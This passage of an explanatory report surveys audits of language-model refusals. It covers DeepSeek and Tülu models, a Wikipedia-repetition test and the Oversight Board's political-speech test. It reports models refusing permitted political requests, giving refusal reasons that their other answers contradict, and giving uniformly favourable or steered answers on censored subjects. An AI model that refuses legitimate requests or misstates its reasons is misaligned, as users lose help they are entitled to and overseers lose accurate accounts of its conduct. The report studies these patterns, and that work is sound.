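The safety data were used at least partly in SFT. Rager and colleagues do not clearly say which stage used them, but in Du and colleagues' test, Tülu 3 already refused 99% of harmful requests after SFT alone. A later training recipe, which Tice and colleagues adapted from Olmo 3, used the same three safety datasets in both stages, with 150,000 examples in SFT and 26,000 pairs in DPO. If Tülu 3's developers did something similar, even its public data would not show how much each stage contributed.

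### Political subjects in a DeepSeek model

Rager and colleagues also searched for subjects declined by Llama 3.3 70B and by a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that DeepSeek had built from it. Both models declined many requests about subjects such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. The DeepSeek version also declined Chinese political subjects that Llama discussed, including Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and censorship.

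The DeepSeek version started from Llama 3.3, so the new refusals probably come from DeepSeek's further training. That training was distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the answers of a larger one, in this case the full DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model could therefore have learned to avoid these subjects by imitation, without any preference tuning of its own. This would not explain how the full R1 learned to avoid them.

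Asking Tülu 3 what it would not discuss worked almost as well as a search. The same method did not reveal these political subjects in the DeepSeek version, where the refusals were most controversial.

The researchers found another possible source of refusals in R1-1776, a version that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove this censorship. At full precision, the model discussed the Chinese political subjects. A compressed version, which stored each parameter in eight bits to save computing power, refused to discuss ten groups of them. Compression had brought back refusals that training had removed, even though it involves no new preferences. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version but was serving customers the compressed one, and it fixed the problem in April 2025.

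### Refusing to repeat Wikipedia

Developers can change a deployed model or its filters without telling users, so an audit can soon be out of date. Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeated the same test about every two weeks in summer 2025 (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asked each model to repeat the text. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation tool, a separate program that flags harmful content.

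Few people ask a chatbot to copy out an encyclopedia article, but differences in refusals between subjects are still informative because the request is the same for every subject and the text is usually neutral.

GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's chatbot refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On subjects heavily censored in China, it refused about 31% of pages, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

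Most of the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may concern length, although the drop seems to support OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. Excessive length was a stated reason in about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without these refusals, both models refused slightly more than 1% of pages. It is unclear whether length was the real reason. GPT-4.1 gave both length and sensitivity as reasons for declining to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs, but it copied out longer pages more than 380 times over the repeated rounds of testing.

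Some refusal rates changed suddenly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation tool showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages on abortion, which raised its rate for that subject from 0% to 20%. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was then passing a law against distributors of abortion medication, but they have no evidence of a connection.

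These jumps involve only a few pages, and the regular test requested each page once per round. When the researchers made 100 requests for GPT-4.1 to repeat a page on anti-abortion movements that it had previously accepted, it refused 75. It also explicitly refused 88 of 100 requests for the main abortion page, but never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. By then, the model clearly often refused to repeat pages on abortion, but without similar repeated requests from earlier rounds, it is harder to tell how much of the increase was a real change and how much was chance.

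The moderation tool also flagged different subjects from those the chat models refused. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures. The tool flagged 2.4% of all pages, mostly for violence, including a biographical passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

### Criticism of leaders and governments

The best recent test of whether models decline political topics is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is financed by a Meta-funded trust. In March 2026, it asked ten models to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the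 United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The board sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address, so local law did not forbid them. The table shows how much eight of the models differed.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
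|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The requests were identical except for their target, so the results are good evidence that some models respond to the political subject itself, but weaker evidence that speech laws are the reason. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer about Turkey's president, although Turkey is one of the restrictive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, a permissive place, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan's dispute with China may matter more than its own speech laws.

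Concern for users' safety could also explain some refusals, since handing out a flyer against the Saudi government is more dangerous than handing out one against the British government. Models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. But that concern cannot justify refusing a user in Australia who plans to protest there.

The models' explanations for their refusals were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes responded that it would not produce such material about any political leader, and it refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping. But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused flyers about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. A model can repeat a plausible reason from its training text even if that reason did not cause the refusal.

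The Oversight Board used the same system prompt for every model and turned off the cloud providers' optional filters, so differences between places probably came from the models themselves. The board could not tell whether those differences arose in pre-training or later.

### Questions of opinion

The Oversight Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job or deserved support. The models refused 41% of these questions, with no difference between restrictive and permissive places. In an earlier test, Llama 2 7B Chat, released in 2023, refused 51.4% of opinion questions. The two tests used different questions, so their results don't establish a trend.

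The 41% average also combines very different results from different developers. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models almost never refused, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the models that refused most often. Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's newer model, answered nearly all questions of a kind that Meta's older model often declined. Anthropic trains Claude to withhold its opinions on contested political questions, so Claude's refusals were probably intended.

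An answer that gave both sides equally without a final yes or no counted as a refusal. This is reasonable, because the user had explicitly asked for a yes or no, but it means some refusals were informative answers, so the rate doesn't measure how often models refuse to discuss politics.

Models that did answer could still be slanted. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek V3.2 gave about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable, which a count of refusals would not show.

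### A case of "learned incapacity"

A case report from December 2025 introduced the term "learned incapacity" to describe how a chatbot performed normally on most subjects but repeatedly declined ones related to its provider's policies. The evidence comes from one long conversation, and because each answer depends on what came before, an early refusal can make later ones more likely. The case shows that such a pattern can occur, but not how common it is or whether RLHF caused it, even though the word "learned" implies that training did.

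### Why audits rarely identify the cause

According to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them political. A company could comply by adding refusals to its supervised examples, rewarding refusals in preference tuning, writing a system prompt or installing a filter. Users might see the same apology in each case. A refusal can therefore result from both a government rule and preference tuning, since the rule may determine which answers the tuning rewards.

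Governments can also influence a model without giving its developer any instructions. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* of American models trained partly on foreign-language text that governments had influenced. Asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said China is generally not considered one. Asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. A slant like this can come from pre-training text, before RLHF begins.

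The form of a refusal sometimes provides a clue to its cause. In Dai and colleagues' test, DeepSeek's service often returned an error code instead of a written answer, which suggests a filter. An apology in the model's usual style is harder to interpret, because the model could have learned it in supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning, or could be following a system prompt.

Open-weight models make it easier to rule out filters, because an auditor can run them without the developer's service. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 to distinguish restrictions in the parameters from those imposed by an outside filter. Researchers have reduced R1's political refusals by fine-tuning it on factual answers to questions it had declined. This shows that at least some of the refusals came from the model itself, but not which training stage taught them, because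 further training can remove a refusal learned at any stage.

Audits of closed models depend more on the developer's cooperation. For example, an auditor with access to both Fable and Mythos could send them the same harmless biology requests and measure how many refusals come from Fable's stronger filters.

Counting only refusals can also make a model look less restricted than it is. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied how several models handle politically censored subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. In one model family, refusals fell to zero over three generations, while answers that steered users towards an approved account of the subject became more common.
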